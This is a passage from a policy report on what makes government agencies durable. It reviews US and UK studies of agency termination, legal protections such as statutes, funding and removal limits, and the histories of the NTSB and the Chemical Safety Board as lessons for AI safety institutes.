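| Founded by statute | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than for agencies founded by executive action | Congress may use statutes for agencies it already values |
| Seats reserved for both parties | More than twice as high as without | Only 23 agencies |
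| Leaders with fixed terms | About 35 percent, against 25 percent without | Statistically the weakest result |
| Regulates an industry | About 48 percent, against 25 percent for others | A function of the agency, which its designers can't simply add |

Few of the agencies in the data were old enough to have lasted fifty years, so these percentages depend heavily on the shape of the curve Lewis fitted. The direction of the results is more reliable than their size. He also found that agencies run by a commission without these protections were less durable than those with a single head, even though commissions are often considered more independent.

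Lewis argues that insulated agencies stay close to what the typical member of Congress wants, so Congress has little reason to close them. He assumed this link because no measure exists for comparing the policies of several hundred agencies. Powerful supporters may also secure a statute and fixed terms for an agency and later protect it from closure. Lewis accounted for an agency's function and for whether government was divided when it was founded, but he had no measure of its support among the groups it served.

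*Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which follows agencies in the Swedish executive from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often restructure their bureaucracies to remove the protections their predecessors built in. If so, insulating an agency may delay a determined government without stopping it.

Whether an AI body is created by statute or by executive order matters a good deal. William Howell and David Lewis showed in *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002) that agencies presidents create by themselves are less insulated from presidential control than those Congress creates. A president who founds an agency has no reason to limit his own control over it, so such agencies tend to lack several protections at once. Only 42 percent of the agencies in Lewis's 2004 data were founded by statute.

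Carpenter and Lewis also grouped the agencies without a statute by who founded them. Their estimates imply that agencies founded by a department's own order had about twice the hazard of termination of agencies founded by statute, and those founded by a president's executive order had almost three times the hazard. The US AI Safety Institute falls somewhere between the department and president groups, because NIST set it up after a presidential directive.

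Authority can also move down within an agency, when its politically appointed head formally delegates a power to career staff. *Strategic Subdelegation* (Brian Feinstein and Jennifer Nou, 2023) found that later appointees rarely revoke these delegations. A new head could usually do so with a signature, so legal difficulty can't be the main reason. Perhaps nobody notices the delegation, or the head is too busy to take the decisions back. The head may also be able to influence the career official without revoking the delegation, in which case the low revocation rate would be weak evidence of who really decides.

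### Ministers and public bodies in Britain

A British government with a majority in Parliament can close a body more easily than an American president can, because no separately elected branch can block it. One would therefore expect changes of party to threaten British bodies more than American ones. Greasley and Hanretty (2014) tested this in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, using 723 bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. Unlike Lewis, they included advisory committees and research councils.

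Greasley and Hanretty recorded 420 endings of British bodies over 5,713 body-years, or about 7.4 percent a year. At a constant rate, just under half of such bodies would last ten years. The researchers counted mergers, splits and absorptions as endings because they reasoned that a body's reputation belongs to a particular named organisation, and that a merged successor has to earn its own. This definition is broader than the one used for American bodies, so the difference in rates doesn't show that British bodies are twice as fragile.

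Party change did not have the expected effect. A greater distance between the current and founding governments on a left–right scale had almost no effect on a body's risk of being closed, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out anything like the American effect. At ordinary levels of public debt, right-wing governments closed more bodies, whoever had founded them.

The purpose of the body also mattered. Greasley and Hanretty sorted the bodies by their main reason for existing. Regulators had about half the hazard of bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Bodies that provided expertise had a hazard about a quarter lower than bodies that represented groups, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The sorting was partly a matter of judgement, and the two researchers at first agreed on only 76 percent of the bodies.

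Legal form made a clearer difference. At any given time, bodies with executive functions and departments without a minister were a little over half as likely to be abolished as advisory bodies, which often have few staff and no budget of their own. O'Leary (2015) found a larger gap in October 2010, when a new coalition government announced a drastic cut in the number of public bodies and advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be listed for abolition or merger. Political turnover had no significant effect in that study either.

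Anthony Bertelli and Andrew Sinclair have argued that governments face different incentives when they reorganise many bodies at once than when they deal with them one by one. This may help explain why advisory bodies did so badly in 2010. A minister has little to gain from closing a single obscure committee, but when a government has promised to cut hundreds of bodies, closing each small committee brings it closer to that total with almost no downside.

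Party change is also a crude measure of political change in Britain, where a prime minister can replace a minister at any time. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James and colleagues (2015) studied a different group of bodies, the executive agencies that deliver services within government departments, from 1989 to 2012. They found that ministers tend to make their mark by closing agencies that earlier ministers created, and that heavy media attention to an agency makes this more likely. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on money from the government's budget were somewhat less likely to be closed.

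These results are hard to reconcile with the learning model, in which politicians close agencies that have turned out badly. If that were the main reason for closures, the replacements should have done better on average. Targets may be a poor measure of what ministers care about, though, since an agency can meet all of them in the year of a scandal. UK AISI is part of a government department and has no statute, so its exposure to a new minister is closer to that of these executive agencies than to that of a regulator such as Ofcom.

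### Erosion or shelter?

American regulatory agencies were almost twice as likely as other agencies to last fifty years, and British advisory bodies closed sooner than bodies with executive functions. The erosion prediction, that industry wears authority down once the public loses interest, implies instead that regulators should be in more danger than bodies that only advise. Industries evidently don't often get their regulators abolished. Large firms may even want to keep a regulator that reassures their customers, and they can press for weaker rules without abolishing it.

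A risk of closure that peaks some years after a body's founding would fit erosion, because public interest has usually faded by then, but it would fit the learning model equally well. Neither Lewis nor Carpenter and Lewis measured public attention, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Carpenter and Lewis suggested that later researchers test whether records of scandals, hearings and press reports predict closures.

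The study by James and colleagues gives the most direct support for the shelter prediction, that politicians leave experts alone while nobody is watching. Ministers were more likely to close a predecessor's agency when it received media attention. Some of this association could run in the other direction, since journalists write about an agency when they hear that a minister wants to close it. Attention to an agency also differs from attention to the problem it deals with, so an AI institute could be out of the news while the public worries a great deal about AI.

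Obscurity does not reliably protect a public body, though. An obscure body has few enemies, but few people would object if it closed. The advisory bodies that filled the 2010 list were mostly unknown to the public. The Apple and Pear Research Council, funded by a levy on growers, closed in 2003 after its industry had shrunk and a review had criticised its performance. Another council took over its work.

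On the whole, the evidence on survival favours shelter over erosion for bodies with a statute and a substantial staff, but supports neither for small advisory bodies. There is stronger evidence that bodies close because a hostile president or a new minister arrives than because of public attention, at least in the United States and among British executive agencies. An institute that one minister or president founded as a personal initiative is therefore vulnerable to closure, even if its work is excellent.

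### Survival without influence

Counts of closures miss bodies that lose their authority but stay open. Carpenter and Lewis accept in a note that budget cuts can leave an agency effectively dead, and name the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Civil Aeronautics Board as arguable cases. They left such cases out because they thought them rare and often a step towards formal closure, but they give no data for either claim. An agency that kept its budget but lost its influence would not even count as such a case.

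In Britain, a change of governing party doesn't appear to affect whether public bodies survive, and this may be a sign that the bodies have lost authority. Greasley and Hanretty suggest three explanations. British governments may not build their own preferences into new bodies as American ones do. They may keep bodies their opponents created so that their own will be kept later. Or bodies may adapt to each new government just enough that it sees no need to close them. If the last explanation is right, some bodies in the data survived because they stopped telling ministers things the ministers didn't want to hear.

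The data can't distinguish the survival of Britain's Food Standards Agency from success. A decade of food scares, including the cattle disease BSE, had destroyed much of the public's confidence in the agriculture ministry, which was responsible for both promoting farming and keeping food safe. The Labour government elected in 1997 set up an independent agency, which began work in 2000. It soon showed some independence by declining to support ministers' claims that organic food was healthier, and also disappointed campaigners who wanted it to condemn genetically modified crops.

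In 2010, newspapers reported that the UK's new coalition government was considering abolishing the Food Standards Agency. The government kept the agency and its responsibility for food safety, but moved food labelling and checks on whether food is what it is sold as back to departments run by ministers. The agency had taken positions on labelling that retailers opposed. A few years later, investigators found horse meat in ready meals sold as beef. The National Audit Office and the chair of the parliamentary committee responsible both linked the scandal to the 2010 changes.

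## Which legal and political arrangements protect a body's authority?

When British ministers took food labelling away from the Food Standards Agency in 2010, they left the Act of Parliament that founded it in force. The Act kept the agency in existence but did not stop ministers from reassigning its work. One way to judge such an arrangement is to ask who can undo it alone. A minister can drop a promise made in a speech, whereas repealing an American statute normally takes both chambers of Congress and the president.

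### Why politicians tie their successors' hands

Terry Moe, a political scientist, argued in 1989 that politicians insulate agencies because they fear losing office. A coalition in power can create an agency, but its opponents will control that agency if they win the next election. Interest groups value a new policy less if they expect it to be short-lived. In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001), de Figueiredo lists the protections Moe identified. The coalition can write detailed rules into the statute, hire professionals who will defend their own autonomy, limit political oversight, place the agency in a friendly part of government and give the courts a larger role.

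Moe did not think these restrictions produced good administration. They also bind the agency's founders, and nobody who only wanted the work done well would choose them. In *Power and Political Institutions*, Moe adds that the losers in a legislature have to live under the agency that the winners designed, whereas people who dislike a commercial contract can refuse to sign it. The losers therefore have a reason to attack the agency when they gain power.

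Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, also in 1989, saw insulation as a way for politicians who share power to make a deal believable. Suppose the strictness of a safety rule runs from 0 to 10 and is now at 2. The Senate wants 4, the House wants 5 and the president wants 9, so all three would prefer 5 to the current rule. But if Congress creates an agency to set the rule and the president controls it, he can move the rule to 9 and veto any bill to lower it. Both chambers like 9 even less than 2, so they refuse to create the agency, and all three are worse off than they would be at 5.

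The president could promise to stop at 5, but Congress would have no reason to believe him. Procedures written into the statute are more convincing. If the agency has to publish its evidence, hear objections and defend its reasons in court, it can't easily get to 9. Here the partners to a deal are protecting themselves from one another, rather than from their enemies, as a coalition does in Moe's account.

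Lewis's objection that a new majority can repeal the protections applies to both accounts. An election defeat makes the protections necessary, but it also gives the winners the votes to remove them.

He answers that American laws are hard to change and that Congress seldom wants to change them because its views shift slowly. Between 1947 and 1996, the position of the median member of Congress on a liberal–conservative scale moved much more slowly than the president's. An agency that kept its policies steady was therefore usually still acceptable to a later Congress, while one that followed each new president was more likely to adopt policies Congress disliked.

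Whether politicians insulate their programmes also depends on their electoral prospects. De Figueiredo modelled two groups that compete for power over many elections and can either dismantle each other's programmes or leave them alone. If one group nearly always wins, only the weaker one insulates its programmes. Closer elections make it easier for the groups to keep leaving each other's programmes alone, though they can also lead both to insulate. Greasley and Hanretty similarly suggest that British parties spare bodies that their rivals set up in the hope of the same treatment.

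### A founding statute

When a statute creates a body, closing it is up to the legislature. In the United States, a repeal has to pass the House and the Senate, where a minority can usually insist on 60 votes out of 100. The president then has to sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. A coalition that has lost the presidency and the House may still be able to defend its agency in the Senate. Moe and Michael Caldwell concluded in 1994 that laws passed under this system tend to stay in force.

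Moe and Caldwell thought statutes protected a body's authority much less in parliamentary systems such as Britain's, where a government with a reliable majority in the House of Commons can repeal almost any Act. The House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year, and the courts can't strike an Act down. According to Moe and Caldwell, politicians in such systems make policies last instead by delivering benefits early, spreading them widely and organising the people who receive them. A testing body can't do much of this, because hardly anyone notices the benefits of its work.

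Legislatures sometimes let the executive reorganise agencies. For most of the time between 1945 and the early 1980s, American presidents could submit plans to merge or close agencies, and the plans took effect unless Congress objected in time. Congress shielded some agencies by excluding them from these plans. The president's authority lapsed after the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983. Britain's Public Bodies Act 2011, passed after the 2010 cull of public bodies, similarly let ministers abolish or merge listed statutory bodies by order, with a vote in each house but no new Act.

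A statute also doesn't guarantee a body's funding. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by defunding it, but the law that founded the office is still in force.

### Money outside the yearly budget

Most American agencies depend on Congress for money every year, but the president's budget office reviews their requests first. Under the 1996 rules Lewis describes, officials couldn't give Congress their own estimates unless it asked, and the budget office cleared their budget testimony in advance. Witnesses had to answer questions frankly but were told not to volunteer opinions that conflicted with the president's programme. Congress has exempted some agencies from this review and lets others send their requests to Congress and the budget office at the same time.

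Fees, levies or a permanent right to draw on a fund provide stronger protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, founded after the 2008 crisis, can draw money from the Federal Reserve up to a legal cap, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. Separate funding kept the bureau out of the annual budget fight, but it didn't stop an acting director chosen by the president from telling the Federal Reserve in February 2025 that the bureau needed nothing for the next quarter. That July, Congress cut the cap by almost half in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

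Presidents can also hold back money that Congress has approved. In August 2025 the Trump administration withheld about $4 billion in foreign aid shortly before the authority to spend it expired, and the Supreme Court allowed this while the litigation continued.

### Fixed terms and limits on dismissal

A fixed term sets the date by which an official must leave, but doesn't guarantee that she can stay until then. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the commissioner of labor statistics hours after her bureau published weak employment figures. She was less than two years into a four-year term, but no law limited his grounds for dismissing her.

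The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, had that further protection. Its five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these faults, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

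On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it for him. An agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, as the FTC does by making binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies.

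The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. The ruling leaves open whether the president can also directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint, and it could weaken the job protection of ordinary civil servants. At a testing laboratory, the evaluators' job protection may matter more than the director's, because the evaluators write the findings.

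The dissenting justices objected that the majority had unsettled more than a century of practice. The majority replied that agencies independent of the president are still subject to politics and are often more responsive to Congress. This is close to Lewis's explanation of why insulated agencies last. If he was right, the ruling should make these agencies less durable, because each new president can now pull them away from what Congress wants, and later Congresses will have less reason to defend them.

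In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court treated the central bank differently and kept the legal limits on dismissing Federal Reserve governors, citing the bank's distinct history. Ballotpedia reports that the vote was 5–4 and that the ruling left one governor, Lisa Cook, in office until her case ends. The courts have not yet decided whether the president had good cause to dismiss her. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the ruling narrow and says the Court based it on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. The bank's exception rests on the history of the national banks of the early republic, so it would be little help to a new technology agency.

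Leaders of bodies that exercise no executive power may still be protected from removal. The Supreme Court repeated a distinction from an earlier case between suing on the public's behalf and only investigating and informing, which can count as assisting Congress. Congress could therefore probably protect the head of a body that tests AI models and reports to Congress, but not an official who can keep a model off the market. The head of a laboratory inside the Commerce Department would have a weaker claim to protection, because the laboratory works for the president's own officials. Americans designing a new body may have to choose between protecting its leaders and giving it binding powers.

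Congress has other ways to restrain a president, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, and Congress can require a minimum number of members (a quorum) or a supermajority before a commission acts. But a quorum rule meant to stop a president from using a commission can also let him disable it by dismissing members. The National Labor Relations Board couldn't decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had dismissed one of its members and left it without a quorum.

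A month before the ruling, Jamison argued in *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* (2026) that limits on dismissal are only one part of independence and that other safeguards can compensate. He is mainly concerned about companies that invest heavily and then find that the regulator has changed the terms. He recommends more specific statutes, stricter procedures, greater disclosure and rules that can't be changed for a set period. Most of these safeguards work only if courts enforce them.

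### Old statutes in a new crisis

The courts have also become less willing to let agencies stretch their existing powers. From 1984, the *Chevron* ruling required judges to accept the responsible agency's interpretation of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. Judges now interpret such statutes themselves and treat the agency's view as persuasive at most.

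Suppose a law from the 1970s lets an agency regulate "hazardous equipment", and the agency decides that the term covers an AI model. Under *Chevron*, the agency could have won in court with a reasonable reading of the law, but since *Loper Bright* it has to convince a judge that its reading is the best one. The ruling limits agencies less on questions of fact, such as whether the model could help someone build a weapon, because judges still give their findings considerable weight. Congress can also still explicitly give an agency discretion.

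The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. It requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress, and a plausible reading of a broad phrase is not enough. The Supreme Court first used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

In two cases from the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Supreme Court ruled against agencies that had based emergency measures on older laws. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had banned many evictions under a 1944 law that allows measures to stop disease spreading between states. The law's examples include fumigation and pest control, and in August 2021 the Court held that it didn't authorize the eviction ban. In January 2022 the Court blocked a workplace safety agency's rule requiring about 84 million workers to be vaccinated or regularly tested.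 The agency had relied on a 1970 law, which the Court thought covered hazards at work rather than public health in general.

An agency facing a new kind of crisis is likely to want a large power it has never used before, and both the size and the novelty of that power make judges suspicious. The agency may have to ask Congress for the power, and Congress might act quickly while the public is alarmed but is less likely to a year later. A more detailed original statute only partly solves this, because legislators can't describe a technology that doesn't exist yet.

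*Loper Bright* can also make authority more durable. Under *Chevron*, a new administration could replace one reasonable interpretation of a statute with another, as the Federal Communications Commission did several times with its rules on internet providers. Once a court has settled the best interpretation, a hostile appointee can't reverse it as easily.

Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* places *Slaughter* in a line of decisions that limit regulators. The decisions give presidents more power over who runs an agency and judges more power over what the law allows it to do. They hardly affect an institute that tests models by agreement and can't issue orders.

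### Duties to answer and to publish

Advisers gain some authority if the law requires ministers to answer them. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 created an expert committee that recommends limits on emissions and reports on progress each year. Ministers can reject its advice, but they must reply to its progress reports in Parliament and publish their reasons if they set a different limit from the one it recommended.

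A duty to reply doesn't constrain ministers who are willing to reject advice. In 2023 the committee advised against expanding any airport until the government had a framework for managing capacity across the country. The government replied, as the Act required, and rejected the advice. Courts can enforce the duty to reply but have little say over the quality of the reply. A future majority could also repeal the whole Act, as the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to do in October 2025. But if the duty rests only on a minister's promise, the next minister can drop it without a vote.

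When the law requires a report to be published, officials cannot legally suppress its unwelcome findings, but they can still delay the report or change who writes it. A 1990 law requires the US government to produce an assessment of climate change at least every four years. The administration of George W. Bush missed the 2004 deadline, and in 2007 a federal court ordered it to produce the assessment. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 volunteers chosen to write the next edition, though the law still required the government to produce it.

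A duty to publish works best when it sets a deadline and gives someone the right to sue. Without a deadline, an official can block a report without refusing permission to publish it, by keeping it under review indefinitely. An exception for national security is hard to avoid in AI testing, and the official who decides what it covers effectively controls publication.

### Skills and reputation

Even without legal protection, a body is harder for ministers to overrule if nobody else can do its work. This advantage lasts only until someone else learns how or the staff leave for better pay. The Forensic Science Service, a company owned by the British government, once did most of the laboratory work for police in England and Wales. By 2010 it faced private competitors, police forces were doing more of the work themselves, and it was losing about £2 million a month. The government closed it in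 2012. AI testers are in a more precarious position because the developers have both the models and many of the people who know how to test them.

Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) gives the fullest account of reputation as a source of authority. It compares the US Post Office, the Department of Agriculture and the Department of the Interior between 1862 and 1928. All three answered to the same presidents and Congresses, but the Post Office and Agriculture gained considerable freedom to make policy, while Interior mostly did not.

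Carpenter argued that agencies gain this freedom when their leaders have aims of their own, the skills to achieve them, and supporters in many different groups. An agency's reputation is much harder to destroy when it is shared by farmers, newspapers, scientists and reformers than when it rests on one party or industry. Politicians then defer to the agency even if they disagree with it, because overruling it would harm them more than giving way.

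Gifford Pinchot, the first head of the US Forest Service, built support among conservationists, scientists and the press. President Taft dismissed him in January 1910 after he publicly attacked the interior secretary. Taft needed no one else's approval to do this, but the quarrel helped split the Republican Party before Taft lost the 1912 election. The Forest Service kept control of its forests.

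A good reputation can protect a body because ministers can't repeal it as they can a law, though a serious mistake can ruin it. Reputation takes years to build, and it helps only if outsiders can see when the body is overruled. CAISI has had three names in three years and can't publish its findings on models, so few people outside government could tell whether a minister had ignored its good advice.

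### Quiet routes to reversal

Officials who want to weaken a body rarely have to remove its formal protections, because they can start by leaving posts empty. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees who challenge their dismissal, had too few members to decide cases. About 3,800 appeals piled up, even though the law protecting employees had not changed.

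A body's budget can lose value even when a minister can truthfully say that funding has been maintained. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a budget that stays flat for five years loses about 14 percent of its value. If the number of products to test doubles over the same period, the money available for each one falls by 57 percent after inflation.

Transfers can break up a team without closing it. In 2019 the US agriculture secretary moved most jobs in the Economic Research Service, which studies farming and food policy, from Washington to Kansas City. He said the move would save money and bring the researchers closer to farmers, while critics suspected he wanted to punish the researchers for inconvenient findings. Most of the employees who were told to move left the agency instead, and it published fewer reports for a time.

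A change in reporting lines can put a new superior between the experts and the decision. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent regulatory agencies to submit important draft rules to the White House for review. He also barred their staff from adopting legal interpretations that contradicted his own or the attorney general's. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The order needed no vote in Congress, but commissioners who still believed their terms were secure could have resisted it.

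Blocking publication makes all of these changes harder to notice. Most of them also have innocent explanations, since governments sometimes save money, nominees sometimes withdraw and some findings are dangerous to release. A single empty post therefore proves little, but several such changes in the same year, soon after an unwelcome finding, are much stronger evidence that someone wants to weaken the body.

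| Arrangement | Who can undo it alone in the United States | Who can undo it alone in Britain | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, memo or ministerial promise | The president or minister responsible | The minister responsible | None needed |
| Founding statute | Nobody; repeal takes Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | A government with a secure Commons majority, after a possible delay in the Lords | Cut the money, leave posts empty or move the work |
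| Fees or other separate funding | Nobody can change the law alone | A government with a secure majority | The body's head can decline to collect or spend the money |
| Fixed term with limits on dismissal | The president, if the body exercises executive power; the Federal Reserve is an exception | A government with a secure majority, if the limits are in statute | Decline to reappoint, or leave the body without a quorum |
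| Statutory duty to answer advice | Nobody | A government with a secure majority | Reply late, or reject the advice in a few lines |
| Statutory duty to publish | Nobody | A government with a secure majority | Delay clearance, replace the authors or widen a security exception |
| Scarce information or skills | A developer, if access is voluntary | A developer, if access is voluntary | Hire the staff away or pay another supplier |
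| Reputation | Nobody by order | Nobody by order | Keep disagreements secret, or merge the body into another |

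## How have bodies that only investigate and advise fared?

Three American bodies have long worked under the same limit as AI safety institutes. They can investigate, publish and recommend, but they can't forbid anything. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates accidents at industrial plants, and the Office of Financial Research (OFR) looks for risks building up in the financial system. Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, each has a founding statute. The NTSB and CSB have nearly the same legal design, but the NTSB has grown for decades while the CSB has repeatedly had to fight off closure.

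### The National Transportation Safety Board

Congress created the NTSB within the new Department of Transportation, and it opened in April 1967. According to State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*, the board's first 185 employees came from the bureau that had investigated air accidents since 1940, so it started with experienced investigators. But the department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft, and the board often investigated this regulator in its own department.

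In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario. The National Transportation Safety Board, founded five years earlier, recommended changes to the door's lock, but the FAA let the manufacturer arrange them voluntarily. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. At the end of that year Congress passed the Independent Safety Board Act, which took the board out of the Department of Transportation and made it an independent agency from April 1975. The encyclopedia entry *National Transportation Safety Board* says the move was meant to avoid conflicts between agencies.

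The board has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. The law lets the president dismiss them only for the reasons that were once required to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. It also requires the transportation secretary to answer every recommendation the board sends him within 90 days. According to PolicyRisk's *Secretary of Transportation’s Responses to Safety Recommendations*, he can adopt a recommendation in full, adopt part of it or refuse it, and he must give a timetable for whatever he adopts and reasons for whatever he refuses.

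A 2002 law, available on the government's GovInfo site, required the department and its pipeline regulators to "fully comply" with this duty, which suggests that some replies had been late. The duty doesn't cover airlines, manufacturers or state governments. The board also asks them to reply within 90 days, but admits in its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* that it can only recommend and advocate.

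By its fiftieth anniversary in 2017 the board had made more than 14,500 recommendations, and it said that recipients had acted favourably on more than 80 percent of them, ISHN reported. That is a high rate for a body that cannot compel anyone to act, but the board itself decides which responses count as favourable. The percentage also gives a new warning label the same weight as an aircraft redesign, and does not reflect how long recipients took to act. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board began to press for equipment that stops a train automatically when its driver misses a signal. Railways objected to the cost, and Congress did not require the equipment until 2008, weeks after a collision in California killed 25 people. The railways finished installing it in 2020.

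Politicians seem to think that voters like to see the board's advice followed. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood Announces More NTSB Recommendations Completed in 2010* (2012), the secretary took public credit for the number of recommendations his department had completed. Congress has also funded the board generously. The board spent $37 million in 1995 and $127 million in 2023, a rise of about 70 percent after inflation, according to OpenTheBooks, an advocacy group that tracks public spending.

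The board's membership has been less secure than its budget. On 5 May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat whose term ran to the end of 2026. Trump gave no reason, according to Democracy Forward, the legal group representing Brown in his lawsuit over the dismissal. While the lawsuit was still open, the Senate voted 50 to 45 to confirm a pilot and American Airlines executive in his place, Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump’s Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026) reported. In March 2026 Trump also dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican. That left two members from each party and a seat for Trump to fill, Fortune (2026) reported.

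Public attention to air safety was unusually high when Brown lost his post. Three months earlier, an airliner and an army helicopter had collided over Washington, killing 67 people in the deadliest American air accident since 2001. The timing fits the shelter prediction, but Trump was also dismissing members of many less prominent boards in the same months. A purge of Democrats can't fully explain the dismissals either, since it wouldn't have included Inman.

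Brown's case could also test how broadly the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter* applies. The board mostly investigates and informs, which the Court distinguished from exercising executive power, but it also hears appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked. If the courts decide that this small function is enough to remove the members' protection from dismissal, designers of an AI testing body would have good reason not to let it judge cases.

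### The Chemical Safety Board

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The following summer, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than a hundred people to hospital, and in 1989 an explosion at a chemical plant near Houston killed 23 workers. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, modeling it on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Congress had lost patience with how the existing agencies investigated such disasters, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026).

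Much of the CSB's legal design is the same. It also has five members with five-year terms and limits on their dismissal. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the labor secretary must answer its recommendations in writing, though they get 180 days. Neither board's conclusions can be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes companies less afraid of an investigation.

But the CSB did not start work until January 1998, because the government didn't fund it. The Clinton administration at first preferred to leave investigations to the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules. Five years after the law passed, the board had not begun operating, and after ten years it had been working for less than three. A crisis can evidently create enough political pressure to establish a body in law, but not enough to get it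 funded a few years later.

Once the board was running, it was able to publish findings that a company wanted to keep quiet. In 2008 an explosion killed two workers at the Institute plant, which by then belonged to Bayer. The company tried to use a maritime security law to limit what investigators could make public, and its American chief executive later admitted to Congress that this was partly to avoid a debate about the chemical that had leaked at Bhopal. The board published its report anyway. It has issued more than 1,000 recommendations. It can't enforce them, but according to TribLive, companies tend to adopt its guidance.

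All six budgets that Trump has sent to Congress have proposed closing the CSB. The White House argues that it duplicates the work of the EPA and OSHA. Jordan Barab, a former deputy head of OSHA, told WTOP News that those two agencies mainly check whether a company broke an existing rule. The CSB looks for the causes of an accident, which may include tired workers, postponed maintenance or a change of management that no rule covers. The work does overlap somewhat, since all three may send people to the same site. But a regulator that investigates an accident also has to judge its own rules, and that conflict of interest is why the NTSB was separated from the Transportation Department.

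The president can't close a statutory board alone, as Chemical Facility Security News' *CSB and the 119th Congress* (2025) pointed out, so Trump asked Congress to stop funding it. The board's own budget request for the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, was zero dollars, The Spokesman-Review reported. The House's initial bill gave the board $8.2 million and the Senate's gave it $14.4 million. The two chambers agreed on $14 million in a bill that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. Trump signed it on 23 January 2026.

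Within months the House was again considering $8.2 million for the Chemical Safety Board, this time for 2027. On 26 May a tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reports that investigators arrived in the town as the House appropriations committee prepared to debate the cut. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represented the town and sat on the committee, promised to fight for the board's funding. KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reports that the committee approved $14 million on 3 June. A stopgap law then funded federal agencies until 11 December, which postponed the final decision.

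The Longview accident probably made the restoration quicker and easier to defend, which fits the theory that a new disaster restores what a safety body has lost to industry and indifference. But the House might have backed down anyway. Congress had also moved from $8.2 million to $14 million the year before, when no such disaster had struck a committee member's district in the week of the vote.

The CSB has survived, but it is not secure. Its budget has been flat or slightly lower since 2023 while prices have risen, and it has just over 40 employees. From May 2020 until early 2022, the board had only one member. Common Dreams' *'Profits Over Safety'* quotes a post by Gluesenkamp Perez saying that three of the five seats were empty in late May 2026. The board can still give unwelcome advice. Earlier in 2026, while its own closure was under discussion, it publicly called the administration's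 plan to loosen rules on preventing chemical accidents a significant step backwards.

### Why the two boards fared differently

The two statutes are so alike that the boards' different fortunes probably have a cause outside the law. Accidents regularly remind people why both boards exist, but an airliner crash is national news for weeks, while a chemical accident mostly frightens the people who live near the plant. Before Longview, the CSB had investigated only one accident in Washington state, a refinery explosion that killed seven people in 2010. Members of Congress also have a more personal reason to care about air safety, since most of them fly home nearly every weekend and can go a whole career without needing the CSB.

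Airlines also have more to gain from the NTSB than chemical companies have from the CSB. A crash at one airline may stop passengers flying with the others, so the whole industry benefits when an investigator the public trusts finds the cause and says how to fix it. A chemical company's sales don't depend on that trust, because it sells mainly to other companies and not to the neighbours its plant endangers. It may still learn something useful from an investigation, which would explain why so many companies adopt the CSB's advice.

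The CSB's supporters are also fewer and more specialised. Millions of people fly, and most of them can imagine being in a crash. The campaign for the CSB's 2026 budget relied on groups such as the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), whose members sent Congress nearly 850 messages, and IHMM, a professional body for people who handle hazardous materials, whose *Chemical Safety Board Funding* (2026) describes its lobbying. These groups helped the campaign win by a large margin, so a small constituency can be enough to save an agency when nobody powerful is working hard against it. It may not be enough to expand the agency.

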